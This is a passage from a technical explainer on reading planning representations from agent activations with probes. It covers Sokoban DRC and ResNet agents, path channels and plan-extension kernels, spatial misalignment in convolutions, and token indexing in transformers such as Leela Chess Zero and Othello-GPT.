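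A probe can also predict the current board, such as whether a given square contains a box. In Sokoban this is a useful check that the activations line up with the board, but it reveals little else, because the agent's input already shows every box. The same label is much more informative for a model that receives only a list of moves and must infer the position from them.

### Why local labels suit Sokoban

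Each move in Sokoban affects only a few neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues reasoned that an agent might therefore plan in terms of individual squares, particularly a DRC agent, whose activations form a grid. A convolution can extend a route one square at a time by applying the same simple rule at every square, such as "if the square to the left has a RIGHT arrow and this square is free, put a RIGHT arrow here".

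Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues supports this choice. They inspected all 96 channels of their DRC(3,3) agent by hand and found 20 that mark the future paths of boxes in particular directions and 10 that do the same for the agent. Another 29 combine several directions. They also found weights that extend these paths roughly as the rule above describes.

Other games may need different labels. For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Bush and colleagues suggest predicting which bricks the agent will remove over the next ten hits.

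### Predicting another agent's intention

In a game with several players, a probe can also test whether one agent's activations contain information about another's intentions. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an experiment with two agents on a 9 × 7 grid. Each has a private goal at the end of one of three corridors, and they lose reward if they collide at a corridor entrance. Agent A never sees agent B's goal, so it has to infer B's corridor from B's movements. Both agents use the same modified DRC(3,3) network.

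A 1x1 probe on A's cell state predicted B's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start, about chance level for three classes. The score rose to 0.903 by step five.

We would expect this rise if A works out B's goal by watching it. But B has also had five steps to walk towards its corridor, so the board alone may already show where B is going, and the post gives no score for a probe that sees only the board. The author also acknowledges that, because A and B share a network, A's activations may reflect what the network would do in B's place, without any inference about B. When the author added the probe's vector for a corridor to A's activations, A's immediate action probabilities shifted slightly, but its longer-term behaviour didn't change. The experiment shows that B's intention can be decoded from A's activations, but not that A uses it.

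The author then tried the cooking game Overcooked with ready-made agents. Their network compresses the board into 64 numbers before the recurrent layer, so that layer had no separate squares to probe. Adding a vector for "dish" to one agent's activations lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell which dish the change concerned or who was supposed to be holding it.

### When automated researchers choose the target

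Du and Chung's rediscovery test, from October 2026, provides some evidence on what happens when researchers have to find a target themselves. The AI systems had no web access. Of the 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper that they could recover, four were about probing, four about how plans develop, and three about interventions.

The best system, Station, is an environment in which six language-model agents choose their own research directions and read one another's papers. Over three runs, it recovered an average of 75.8% of the findings, including 99.1% of those on probing, 63.9% of those on plan development and 60.5% of those on interventions. The baselines recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, and the best of them found about half of the probing results and none of the others. Du and Chung link the baselines' low scores to the unsuitable probe targets they chose early on.

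One of Station's research agents also chose a poor target at first. It studied how the Sokoban agent updates its information about walls and corridors, which has little to do with planning. After a scheduled review of its own work, it applied the same analysis to boxes and began examining how changes in their positions affect the plan.

The explanation is plausible, but Du and Chung did not test it by giving the baselines better targets. Station also differs from the baselines in its mix of models and how it organises the work. When Du and Chung removed the review sessions and a supervisor that discouraged changes of direction, Station's recovery rate fell to 57.9%. The language models may have seen the original paper during training, although this could also apply to the baselines.

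The scoring also favours the original choice of target. One of the 11 findings requires representations analogous to the two direction labels, another requires a spatially local probe, and a third requires an intervention with the probe's vectors. A system that chose a different target would have had difficulty earning these points, however good its research was.

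## Read one square from convolutional layers

The direction labels assign a class to each square, so a probe needs a separate vector of activations for each square. Convolutional networks usually provide these vectors because they keep their activations on a grid. Researchers studied such networks before anyone looked for plans inside Sokoban agents. McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), searched a chess-playing network for chess concepts, and Mini and colleagues, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), studied an agent that finds its way through mazes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) note that this earlier work examined what the networks represent, not the algorithms they learned.

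### From a tensor to a vector

The activations of one layer form a tensor G of shape height × width × channels. The vector for the square in row y and column x is G[y, x, :], which has 32 entries in the agents of Bush and colleagues. Some software puts the channels first, which makes the vector G[:, y, x]. On a square board, a program that swaps x and y will run without an error but pair each vector with the label of the square mirrored across the diagonal.

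A probe can read many different tensors in a DRC agent. At each tick, every layer computes the gates f, i and o, the proposed content u, a new cell state c and an output h. With three layers and three ticks, there are 54 tensors per environment step (3 × 3 × 6), all of the same shape. Bush and colleagues read the cell state after the last tick and trained a separate probe for each layer. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues instead joined c and h from all three layers into one vector of 192 numbers per square. This gives the probe more information, but its score no longer shows which layer the information came from.

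The hidden state h may be a more important place to look for a stored plan than the cell state c. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2025 by replacing one tensor at a time with its average value at the first tick of each step. Replacing c lowered the agent's performance by 21.3%, while replacing h left it unable to solve any levels. This agent therefore seems to carry most of its information from step to step in h. They also found that c and h look much alike, so a probe may score equally well on either, but h is the better choice for changing the agent's behaviour later. The output gate is also worth probing in this network, because it ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 and can hold signed information of its own.

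The tick matters because some information is present for only part of a step. Four of this network's eight next-action channels mark the next move at the agent's own square, most clearly at the second tick. By the third tick, the other four have spread this information over the entire board. A probe for the next action would therefore find it in different places depending on the tick.

In a ResNet, a researcher can probe each block's activations before the residual addition, after it, or after the nonlinearity that follows. The tensor before the addition contains only what this block contributes, so a probe there can miss a plan that earlier blocks encoded and this block did not change. The sum also includes what earlier blocks contributed. In the ResNet of Bush and colleagues, a ReLU then sets the sum's negative values to zero. They probed the activations after this ReLU, so their probes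 received the same input as the next block. A probe on the sum before the ReLU might score higher by using negative values that no later layer receives.

The number of weights in a probe grows with the area of the patch it reads. Bush and colleagues implemented each probe as a convolution with five output channels. Their 1x1 and 3x3 probes have 160 and 1,440 weights, and the 5x5 and 7x7 probes they also tried have 4,000 and 7,840.

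### When positions stop matching squares

Taking the vector at (x, y) only makes sense if position (x, y) of the tensor still corresponds to square (x, y) of the board. Several common operations break this correspondence.

A 3×3 convolution without padding shrinks an 8×8 grid to 6×6, because the kernel can't be centered on the border squares. Position (0, 0) of the output then corresponds to square (1, 1), and each further unpadded layer increases this offset by one. The offset is detectable from the tensor's shape, and adding the number of unpadded layers to both coordinates corrects it. The border squares no longer have a vector, so they have to be left out. The DRC agents in both groups' studies don't have this problem because they pad the grid to keep its size.

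A convolution with stride 2, or 2×2 pooling, reduces an 8×8 grid to 4×4, so each vector covers four squares. A probe with one set of weights would give all four the same label. This merging is also visible in the layer's output shape. The best remedy is to read an earlier layer. If the plan only appears after the merge, a researcher can train a separate set of weights for each of the four squares in a block, or 640 weights in all. That works if the network stores information about the four squares in different channels.

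Flattening turns the 8 × 8 × 32 tensor into a list of 2,048 numbers. No information is lost, since reshaping the list restores the grid. But each output of the next, fully connected layer combines all squares, so it no longer corresponds to a single square. In Bush and colleagues' ResNet, this layer has 256 units. Reading a plan from it would require separate weights for every square, 64 × 256 × 5 = 81,920 in total, so it is better to probe the last layer that keeps the grid. This was not possible with the Overcooked agents, because their network compressed the board before the recurrent layer.

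Kernels of even width can shift positions without changing the grid's size, which makes the shift harder to notice. A 4×4 kernel, unlike a 3×3 one, has no middle square. Keeping the grid the same size takes three rows of padding, commonly one above and two below. Row y of the output then depends on rows y − 1 to y + 2 of the input, a range centered half a row below y. After two such layers the offset is a full row, and the columns shift in the same way. An object on the board will then tend to appear one row above and one column to the left of its actual square.

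### Shifted channels in a trained agent

The DRC(3,3) agent of Taufeeque and colleagues has two 4×4 convolutions in its encoder, the part that processes the observation before the recurrent layers. In 2025, they noticed that many channels in the agent's activations did not line up with the board. To measure the shifts, they used linear regression to predict each channel of h from 17 features of a square, five describing what was on the square and twelve describing future moves. They repeated the regression with the features moved by up to two squares along each axis, kept the shift with the lowest error, and checked the result for every channel by eye.

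Of the 96 channels, 25 were aligned with the board. Another 69 were one square too high, one square too far left, or both, and the remaining two had other shifts. We would expect the even-sized kernels to shift channels up and left, although the researchers do not give a cause. The 3×3 kernels in later layers must also have contributed, since the shift varies from channel to channel.

Of the 20 channels that mark box routes, 16 are shifted, including all those for UP and LEFT. The 2024 study probed the same network, so these shifts affect how we should read its probe scores. Its description suggests that each probe took all 192 numbers from a single position without correcting for shifts. If so, most of the relevant channels were one square off.

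The F1 of 86.4% for box pushes does not rule this out. Suppose the agent will push a box left across five squares, and the LEFT channel is shifted by one square along that row. Four of its five marks still fall on squares labelled LEFT, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8, and they would be higher on a longer route. A probe misaligned along the direction of travel can therefore do well on long straight routes, with most of its errors at the ends. A shift across the direction of travel would lower F1 much more, because every mark on a straight route would fall on the wrong square.

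There are two simple ways to check for shifts:

- Choose a label that the agent's input makes obvious, such as whether a square contains a box, and train a 1x1 probe for it at every shift of up to two squares. The best score should come at zero. Since the shift can differ between channels, the test is worth repeating with the plan label itself.
- Change one square of the observation, keep the carried state fixed, and record which positions change in the first layer at the first tick. With odd kernels, the affected area is centred on the changed square, except where the edge of the board cuts it off. With even kernels, it may be off centre.

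Once the shifts are known, the researcher can move each channel back into place before training the probe. A 3x3 probe also handles shifts of one square, but it has nine times as many weights as a 1x1 probe and can compute more of the plan itself instead of reading it from the agent.

### How far information travels

After k layers of 3×3 kernels, the vector at a position can depend on a patch of (2k + 1) × (2k + 1) squares centered on that position. Opposite edges of an 8×8 board are seven squares apart, so after seven layers any position can depend on any square. The DRC(3,3) agent makes nine layer passes per step, and the ResNet has two convolutions per block, so one step of the DRC or four of the ResNet's 24 blocks are enough.

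The distance across the board is seven squares, ignoring walls, but a box's route may be much longer if it has to wind around obstacles. A network that builds a route from one end, one square per convolution, needs 20 convolutions for a route of 20 pushes, no matter how small the board is.

The DRC agent also has a faster connection. Each layer takes its own output from the previous tick and computes the mean and the maximum of every channel over the whole board. In the agent of Bush and colleagues, this gives a vector m of 64 numbers. The layer then computes

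p = W m + b

and reshapes the 2,048 entries of p into an 8 × 8 × 32 grid, which becomes part of its next input. The matrix W has 131,072 weights, far more than the 160 of a 1x1 probe.

The mean and maximum can indicate that a channel is active somewhere, for example that a box is still off its target, but not where. W can still send a different signal to each square. The pooled values come from the previous tick, so a change in the observation cannot reach distant squares through pooling until the second tick. The test above therefore uses the first tick.

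The vector at one square can therefore include facts about the entire board. For example, by the last tick, the next-action channels at any square can reveal where the agent will move. A successful 1x1 probe shows that the information is available at the probed square, but not that the network computed it there or that it concerns only that square.

### Probe scores for the DRC agents

Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They did this five times with different starting weights, and the scores hardly varied. They also trained probes of the same widths on the observation to see how much of the plan a probe could work out from the board alone. The table gives the macro F1, averaged from the per-class scores they report.

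| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1x1 probe on the observation can only learn one answer for each of the seven things a square can be. It never predicted UP, DOWN or LEFT for either label. The same kind of probe on the cell state got most directions right, so the agent's cell state at each square holds far more information than what the square contains.

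The scores are higher for boxes than for the agent. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plans on the board, they also found fewer mistakes in the box routes, and most of the mistakes in the agent's route were on stretches where it was not pushing anything. They think the agent first works out where the boxes should go and then fills in its own movements.

Widening the probe from one square to nine raised scores by 0.01 to 0.08 on the cell state, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 on the observation. The 5x5 and 7x7 probes also added little. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores a square's labels at the matching position rather than spreading them over neighbouring positions.

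This is clearest for box pushes in the second layer, where the 3x3 probe gained only 0.01, but in the first and third layers it closed about half the gap between the 1x1 score and a perfect score. The 1x1 scores in these layers also depend on the direction. In the third layer, F1 was 0.88 for UP but 0.81 for LEFT, while with the 3x3 probe all four directions scored between 0.92 and 0.93. We would see the same pattern if the channels for some directions were shifted by a square, as they are in the other group's agent. Bush and colleagues did not test for shifts, and their agent has 3x3 kernels throughout, so any shift would have to be learned. Running the regression test on their network would show whether the channels are shifted.

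Comparing 1x1 and 3x3 probes does not always give a clear answer. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) agent on a small version of Pac-Man with a 13×13 board, where the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. They found little sign of the agent approach direction as defined for Sokoban, so they limited the label to the next 16 steps. A 1x1 probe could then predict whether the agent would visit a square almost as well as a 3x3 probe could, but the 3x3 probe was much better at predicting the direction of the visit. Bush and colleagues leave open whether the agent spreads the direction over neighbouring squares or stores only which squares it will visit, in which case the 3x3 probe may work out the direction by combining information from adjacent squares.

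A repeat of the Sokoban experiment used two other DRC agents, with 500 training and 250 test episodes. Both agents had trained for 100 million steps, compared with 250 million for the main agent. The DRC(1,9) agent solved 84.9% of unseen levels and the DRC(9,1) agent solved 94.2%. For both agents, 1x1 probes clearly outperformed the observation baseline, and 3x3 probes did little better than 1x1 probes.

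In the DRC(9,1) agent, though, this was true only of certain layers. Box push directions were clear in layers 6 to 8 and agent approach directions in layers 8 and 9. Probing only the first few layers would therefore have revealed little of the plan, and probing only the last would have revealed the agent's path but a weaker record of the boxes. In the DRC(3,3) agent, every layer held a good plan by the end of the step, possibly because each layer runs three times, so results from the top layer can return to the bottom one before the probe reads it.

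### A ResNet agent, layer by layer

The ResNet agent carries no state, so it has to build any plan between its first and last layers. Its layers are therefore comparable to the ticks of a DRC agent, and the decoded plan improves across both. Bush and colleagues trained 1x1 and 3x3 probes on the output of each of the 24 blocks. Like the DRC agents, the ResNet seemed to store the labels square by square.

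The scores of the 1x1 probes rose over the early layers and then fell. They peaked at about layer 10 for box push directions and about layer 16 for agent approach directions. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the ResNet also plans how the boxes will move before it plans its own movements.

By layer 4, each position can already depend on every square of the board, yet the box scores kept rising for about six more layers. Limited reach cannot explain a rise that lasts this long, so the extra layers must be doing further computation on information that has already arrived. By layer 10, the network has applied 20 convolutions, enough to extend a route by 20 squares if each convolution adds one square.

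Bush and colleagues do not explain the later fall. The last layers only have to produce one action and an estimate of future reward, so the network may no longer need a map of the whole plan and may overwrite it. In this agent, probe performance for both labels peaks well before the final grid, so it is better to probe all the layers than only the final one, even though that one feeds the action.

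For four example levels, they also drew the box plan at the first step after each of the first ten layers. In one level, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. By layer 10, the plan would have solved two of the four levels.

The paper describes these results as preliminary. They come from a single ResNet, which was tested less thoroughly than the main agent. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also report a plan representation in another ResNet. This supports the basic finding that a stateless agent can contain a readable plan, but it gives no evidence about the order in which the layers build the plan.

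### Path channels

A probe shows that some weighted sum of 32 numbers predicts a push, but not which of the numbers the agent relies on. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a single channel is often enough to predict a push. They call channels that mark future routes "path channels". If a box channel for RIGHT is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right from there. In some channels, a strongly negative value means the same thing. A path channel is equivalent to a probe with only one nonzero weight.

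Their regression on features of the squares shows that these channels hold information about the future. For box channels, the predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real ones, but only 0.21 without the features for future moves. For the channels that mostly mark targets, leaving out those features made little difference (0.77 with them, 0.71 without).

The path channels also hold most of what the agent carries from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the previous value of selected channels and let the network recompute them from the current observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, they also tried random sets of 37 of them, which reduced the number of levels solved by 41.3%.

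There are so many channels partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. A probe trained to predict the next push at each square combines the two kinds without distinguishing them.

### How the kernels build a plan

Because each path channel has a clear meaning, the weights that connect the channels are readable too. A convolutional kernel from the RIGHT channel to itself specifies how a mark at one square affects the marks around it at the next pass. Taufeeque and colleagues use the term "plan extension kernels" for kernels that lengthen a route. Some extend the route forwards, to the next square in the direction of movement, and others extend it backwards.

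In a corridor of eight squares with a box on square 2 and a target on square 8, the box needs six pushes to the right, one from each of squares 2 to 7. In an idealised version of the process, the encoder first marks square 2, where the box is, and square 7, from which a push would reach the target. In the next pass, the forward kernel marks square 3 and the backward kernel marks square 6. One pass later, they mark squares 4 and 5, completing the route. Extending the route from the box alone would have taken five passes instead of two.

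Routes with corners need a second kind of kernel, which passes a mark from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These turn kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so the network tends to continue straight and turns mostly when it has to.

Other channels and the encoder stop a route from extending too far by adding negative values at targets, at walls and behind boxes. Without these values, the forward kernel in the corridor would go on to mark square 8, and the backward kernel would mark square 1. When the box or the agent reaches a new square, the encoder also subtracts the mark for the move just made, so a decoded arrow disappears once the agent has carried out that push.

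Negative values also let the network abandon a route. The extension kernels copy negative marks along a route as they do positive ones. In a 20×20 test level, the network built a route backwards from the target until it ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread back along this route and weakened it, and another branch, which led to the box, replaced it. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the route went straight through the wall.

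They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a mark had faded next to a negative mark. Making the negative value positive kept the mark from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also receive negative values for other reasons, which probably explains part of the difference.

One of these reasons is that the short-term channels for different directions compete at each square, suppressing one another until only the strongest remains. In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both were visible at first, but one displaced the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels between the two channels, both routes remained. Long-term channels don't compete this way, so the network can keep a later push across a square without disturbing an earlier one.

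The agent's path depends partly on the box routes. One channel for the agent moving down copies a channel for boxes moving down, shifted up by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Separate kernels extend the agent's path from there. This is direct evidence that the network plans the box routes first and the agent's path second, as Bush and colleagues inferred from their decoded plans.

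The kernels also explain a failure on large boards. The final fully connected layer only fits the 10×10 boards used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next action from the last grid. The agent could then play on larger boards, but its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. It solved one family of zigzag levels only up to 15×15. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 made the marks last longer, and the agent then solved these levels up to 25×25. Larger increases could leave it stuck on wrong routes.

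### What the channels add to a probe's reading

A probe decodes a snapshot of the agent's plan. Bush and colleagues suggested from such snapshots alone that their agent searches forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels in the other group's agent confirm that this kind of search takes place.

The weights also give evidence on whether the agent evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value for each plan and no sign that the agent compares several. The competition between directions is a simple comparison, but it scores routes by the strength of their marks, not by how good they are. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly drawn routes for the same box, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose marks were stronger. When the longer route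 had three squares missing, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes because they take fewer passes to complete, not because it counts their steps.

A probe can mislead because it puts weight on every channel that helps it predict, including some that only happen to be active at the same time as the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues blame these extra channels for the weaker control they got when steering the agent with probes.

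Labelling the channels took far more work than training a probe. The researchers had to inspect all 96 by hand, and 21 still have no label. Labelling was possible only because this network stores each direction in its own channels. If a network stored RIGHT as a mixture of ten channels, a linear probe could still find it, but someone inspecting one channel at a time might miss it.

To check whether their findings were specific to one network, they trained four more DRC(3,3) agents and searched them automatically for channels that predict future moves. They found 28 to 36 such channels in each, along with similar extension kernels. The automatic search is less exact than labelling by hand, since on the first network it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. They also cannot explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Nobody has yet traced a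 ResNet's plan to its weights in this way, so it is unknown whether a stateless agent builds its routes with the same kind of kernels.

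## Read one square from a transformer's residual stream

A square may have its own token, share one with other squares or have none, depending on how the transformer's input represents the board. Even if a square has its own token, attention can copy information about it to other tokens.

### Which vector to take

Write x^l for the activations that enter layer l, with one vector of length d per token. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, a study of a robot-control transformer, write the effect of a layer as

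x^{l+1} = x^l + f^l(x^l)

The function f^l stands for the layer's attention step followed by its small network, here called m. With a single attention head, the vector x_i of token i changes in two steps:

y_i = x_i + Σ_j a_ij V x_j

x_i(new) = y_i + m(y_i)

The attention weights a_ij add up to one over all tokens j, and V is a learned matrix.

Probes usually read the sum after a complete layer, because later layers receive that sum. As in a ResNet, a probe on f^l alone can miss a plan that an earlier layer added to the sum. A model with L layers has L + 1 of these sums, counting the input to the first layer. Some papers number the layers from zero and others from one, so "layer 12" can mean two different vectors.

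Most recent transformers normalise a copy of the vector on its way into attention or the small network and leave the sum itself alone. Layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's d entries, and γ and β are learned parameters. A researcher can therefore probe either x or LN(x). Dividing by σ multiplies every score of a linear probe by the same positive number, so it can't change which class scores highest unless the probe also has constant terms. It does affect training, because vectors with a large σ have more influence on the fit. Probing LN(x) avoids this.

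Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. Its network follows an older design that normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search, using activations taken after normalisation, the form the next layer receives.

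### One token per square

Leela's network has one token for each of the 64 squares. If the tokens follow the rows of the board from the top left, and p other tokens come first, the square in row r and column c of a board with W columns has the index

i = p + r W + c

counting everything from zero. Some models add a summary token, which belongs to no square and collects information for the output. On an 8 × 8 board with one leading summary token, row 2, column 5 is token 1 + 2 × 8 + 5 = 22. Without the summary token it would be token 21. If the tokens ran down the columns instead, it would be token 1 + 5 × 8 + 2 = 43.

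The index also depends on how the input code orients the board. Leela's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the orientation changes after every move. If the code rotates the board by half a turn, token i becomes token 63 − i. If it mirrors the board from top to bottom, row r becomes row 7 − r and the columns stay the same. The labels must be transformed the same way, or half of them will end up on the wrong squares.

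A probe for something visible, such as whether a square contains a box, will catch most of these mistakes if it reads the vectors before the first layer. Attention has not yet mixed the tokens, so each vector contains only its own square's contents and position. The probe should be perfectly accurate at the right index and close to chance at any other. This check is less reliable in later layers, because attention may have copied the same information to a wrong token.

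In Leela's network, every square can attend to every other. Language models usually have causal attention, so a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. If a causal model reads an 8 × 8 board row by row, the vector for row 2, column 5 (counting from 0) depends on at most 22 of the 64 squares, no matter how many layers the model has. That vector cannot contain a plan that accounts for a wall in row 6. In a causal model, the researcher has to read from a token that comes after the whole board, even if each square has its own token.

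### Image patches

Transformers that take images as input usually cut each image into equal patches and turn each patch into a token. If each patch covers 2 × 2 squares, an 8 × 8 board becomes 16 tokens. Row 2, column 5 is the top right square of the patch in row 1, column 2, which is token 1 × 4 + 2 = 6, or 7 with a leading summary token. As with a convolutional layer that merges squares, the probe needs four sets of weights.

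The patches and squares often don't line up. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the squares of an 8 × 8 board are 28 pixels wide, while patches are often 16. The square at row 2, column 5 overlaps nine patches, eight of which also show parts of other squares. The researcher can join the nine vectors into one long input, but the input's length would vary because each square overlaps between four and nine patches. Rescaling the picture would line them up, but the agent might behave differently with pictures unlike those it trained on.

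Averaging the vectors of all tokens gives a probe an input of the same length for any picture. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with π0.5, a robot policy that receives camera images and instructions. They trained a linear probe on successful runs to estimate how much of a task remained, and raised an alarm when the robot fell behind schedule. On six simulated tasks, the alarm score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.788. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so chance is 0.5.

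For a single square, averaging throws away most of what a probe needs. A linear probe with weights w on the average of k token vectors z_i computes

w · (1/k) Σ_i z_i = (1/k) Σ_i w · z_i

so it applies the same weights to every token and adds up the results. It can estimate how many boxes the board contains, but it can only locate one if the tokens' own vectors also encode where the box is. Progress through a task has no location, so averaging costs less there.

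### Moves and text

When a model reads a list of moves, the researcher has to pick a token by which the model has received every move leading to the position, usually the latest one. The probe then has to read every square from that token's vector. Vectors at earlier tokens, which causal models keep in their cache, describe earlier positions.

The simplest solution is to train a separate linear probe for each square. With 64 squares, five classes and vectors of length 768, this requires 245,760 weights, compared with 3,840 for one probe that all squares share. Each probe gets only one example per board, as with whole-board labels.

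The alternative is a single probe that receives the activations g together with the coordinates of the square in question. A linear probe can't use this input properly. If e(r, c) is any encoding of the coordinates, its score for class k is

l_k = w_k · g + u_k · e(r, c)

If a linear probe takes the activations and a square's coordinates as separate inputs, the activations add the same amount to the score at every square. When the player moves from one corner to another, the probe can only raise or lower the "player" score across the whole board. To locate the player, it needs either a hidden layer or a score that multiplies the activations by the coordinates, such as g · A_k e(r, c), where g is the activation vector, A_k is a matrix of weights and e(r, c) encodes the coordinates. If e has a 1 for the chosen square and 0 for all others, this score is exactly the same as that of a separate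 linear probe for each square.

Some text formats list objects instead of squares. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a game in which it sorts shapes into buckets according to a hidden rule. Each object on the board takes up five tokens, for its two coordinates, shape, colour and size. An object's tokens can move within the sequence when the agent clears another object from the list, so a fixed index may not keep pointing to the same object. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the activations at the tokens where the agent chooses a coordinate or a bucket.

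### Why locality is weaker, and how to test it

Information needs seven 3 × 3 convolutions to cross an 8 × 8 board but can cross it in one attention layer, because the attention formula above sums over all tokens j. If a_ij is close to 1, token i receives nearly all of V x_j, wherever square j is. Nothing in the architecture makes a transformer keep information about a square at that square's token.

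Training can lead a transformer to store its plan square by square if its output layer reads moves from individual squares. Leela's network computes a move's score from the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Information about the move therefore has to reach those two tokens, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store future moves in the same way. A Sokoban agent has only a few possible actions and might compute them from a summary token or an average over the board. With that design, the output layer would not give the agent the same reason to store its plan square by square.

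To find out whether a label is local, a researcher can compare a probe on the square's own token with probes on other tokens. The comparison is fair only if all the probes have the same number of weights and the same training data, which requires a separate probe for each pair of square and token. Covering every pair on an 8 × 8 board takes 4,096 probes per layer, but testing eight squares spread over the board against all 64 tokens takes only 512.

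If only the own-token probe beats a probe on the raw observation, the information is local. If probes on all tokens do equally well, the network has spread the information across them, and a high score at the square's own token does not show where the network stores it. High scores at neighbouring tokens are harder to interpret because neighbouring squares have similar labels. A box that moves right from one square often moves right from the next, so a probe can predict a square's label from a neighbouring token that encodes only its own label. The researcher can measure how much this matters by predicting each square's label from its neighbour's true label.

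The comparison has to cover every layer, because a label may be local in the middle of the network and not at the end.

### Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network represents a future move at the squares involved in it, but did not compare probes across tokens in this way. The version of Leela they used has 15 layers, vectors of length 768 and about 109 million parameters. It originally took the last eight board positions as input, but they fine-tuned it to use only the current one, so it is a stateless agent in this setting.

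They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play, and kept 22,500. They discarded puzzles in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves more than 10% probability, and puzzles that Leela failed to solve. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, since otherwise nobody could predict the third move of the line, which is the player's second.

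The probe predicts where the third move lands. It takes the vector h_a at the square a where the first move lands, compares it with the vector h_y at every square y on the board, and gives each y the score

h_y · (Uᵀ V h_a)

where U and V are learned matrices of size 32 × 768. This V belongs to the probe and is not the attention matrix above. The softmax of the 64 scores gives the probability of each square. The form copies the way attention compares two tokens. A further probe of the same kind predicts which square the piece leaves.

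Accuracy for the landing square mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Random guessing would score under 2%, so some of that 15% must come from regularities in the puzzles and in how the input describes the board, but these explain little of the 92%. The 92% is for hard puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is nearly forced. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues' results were weaker on the remaining puzzles.

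Because this probe uses two tokens, it can't show which of them holds the information. The token where the third move lands might encode that a strong move ends there, or the first move's token might encode where to go next. The network's attention suggests that the token holding the information changes with depth. In one head in layer 12, the attention weight from the first move's landing square to the third's was the largest of the 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Activation patching, which swaps in activations from another position, also found that the third move's square was important in layers 10 and 11 and that the first move's square was dominant after layer 12. A probe on the third move's square alone might therefore do best before layer 12, and one on the first move's square after it.

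*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) probed the same network for later moves. Accuracy was lower for moves further ahead, but even for the seventh move it was above that of a random network. Accuracy rose from layer to layer through most of the network, then dropped sharply at the last layer. Cruz suggests that it dropped because the output needs only the next move, so the network has no use for later moves at that point. The drop resembles the one in the late layers of the Sokoban ResNet. Cruz's probes also found information about the opponent's moves.

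The labels in these studies come from the best line of play, whereas the Sokoban labels record what the agent goes on to do. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so that the best line matches the one Leela plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output is a different one. A probe of the same form still predicted the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. On these puzzles, the probe therefore reads a solution that the network computes but does not play. The probe also has to start from the landing square of the correct first move, which the network's output on these puzzles does not supply.

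### Othello-GPT and the choice of classes

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts the next move in an Othello game from the list of earlier moves. The model never receives a picture of the board. The researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer did well, which suggested that the model encodes the board in a non-linear form.

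Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Linear probes worked well when squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

A little algebra shows why this matters. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

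b = m t

If the model encodes m and t as separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but not their product. The four combinations of m and t lie at the corners of a square, with the two black ones at opposite corners. A straight line can put at most three of the four on the correct side. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. A researcher could also train one linear probe on Black's turns, when b = m, and another on White's, when b = −m.

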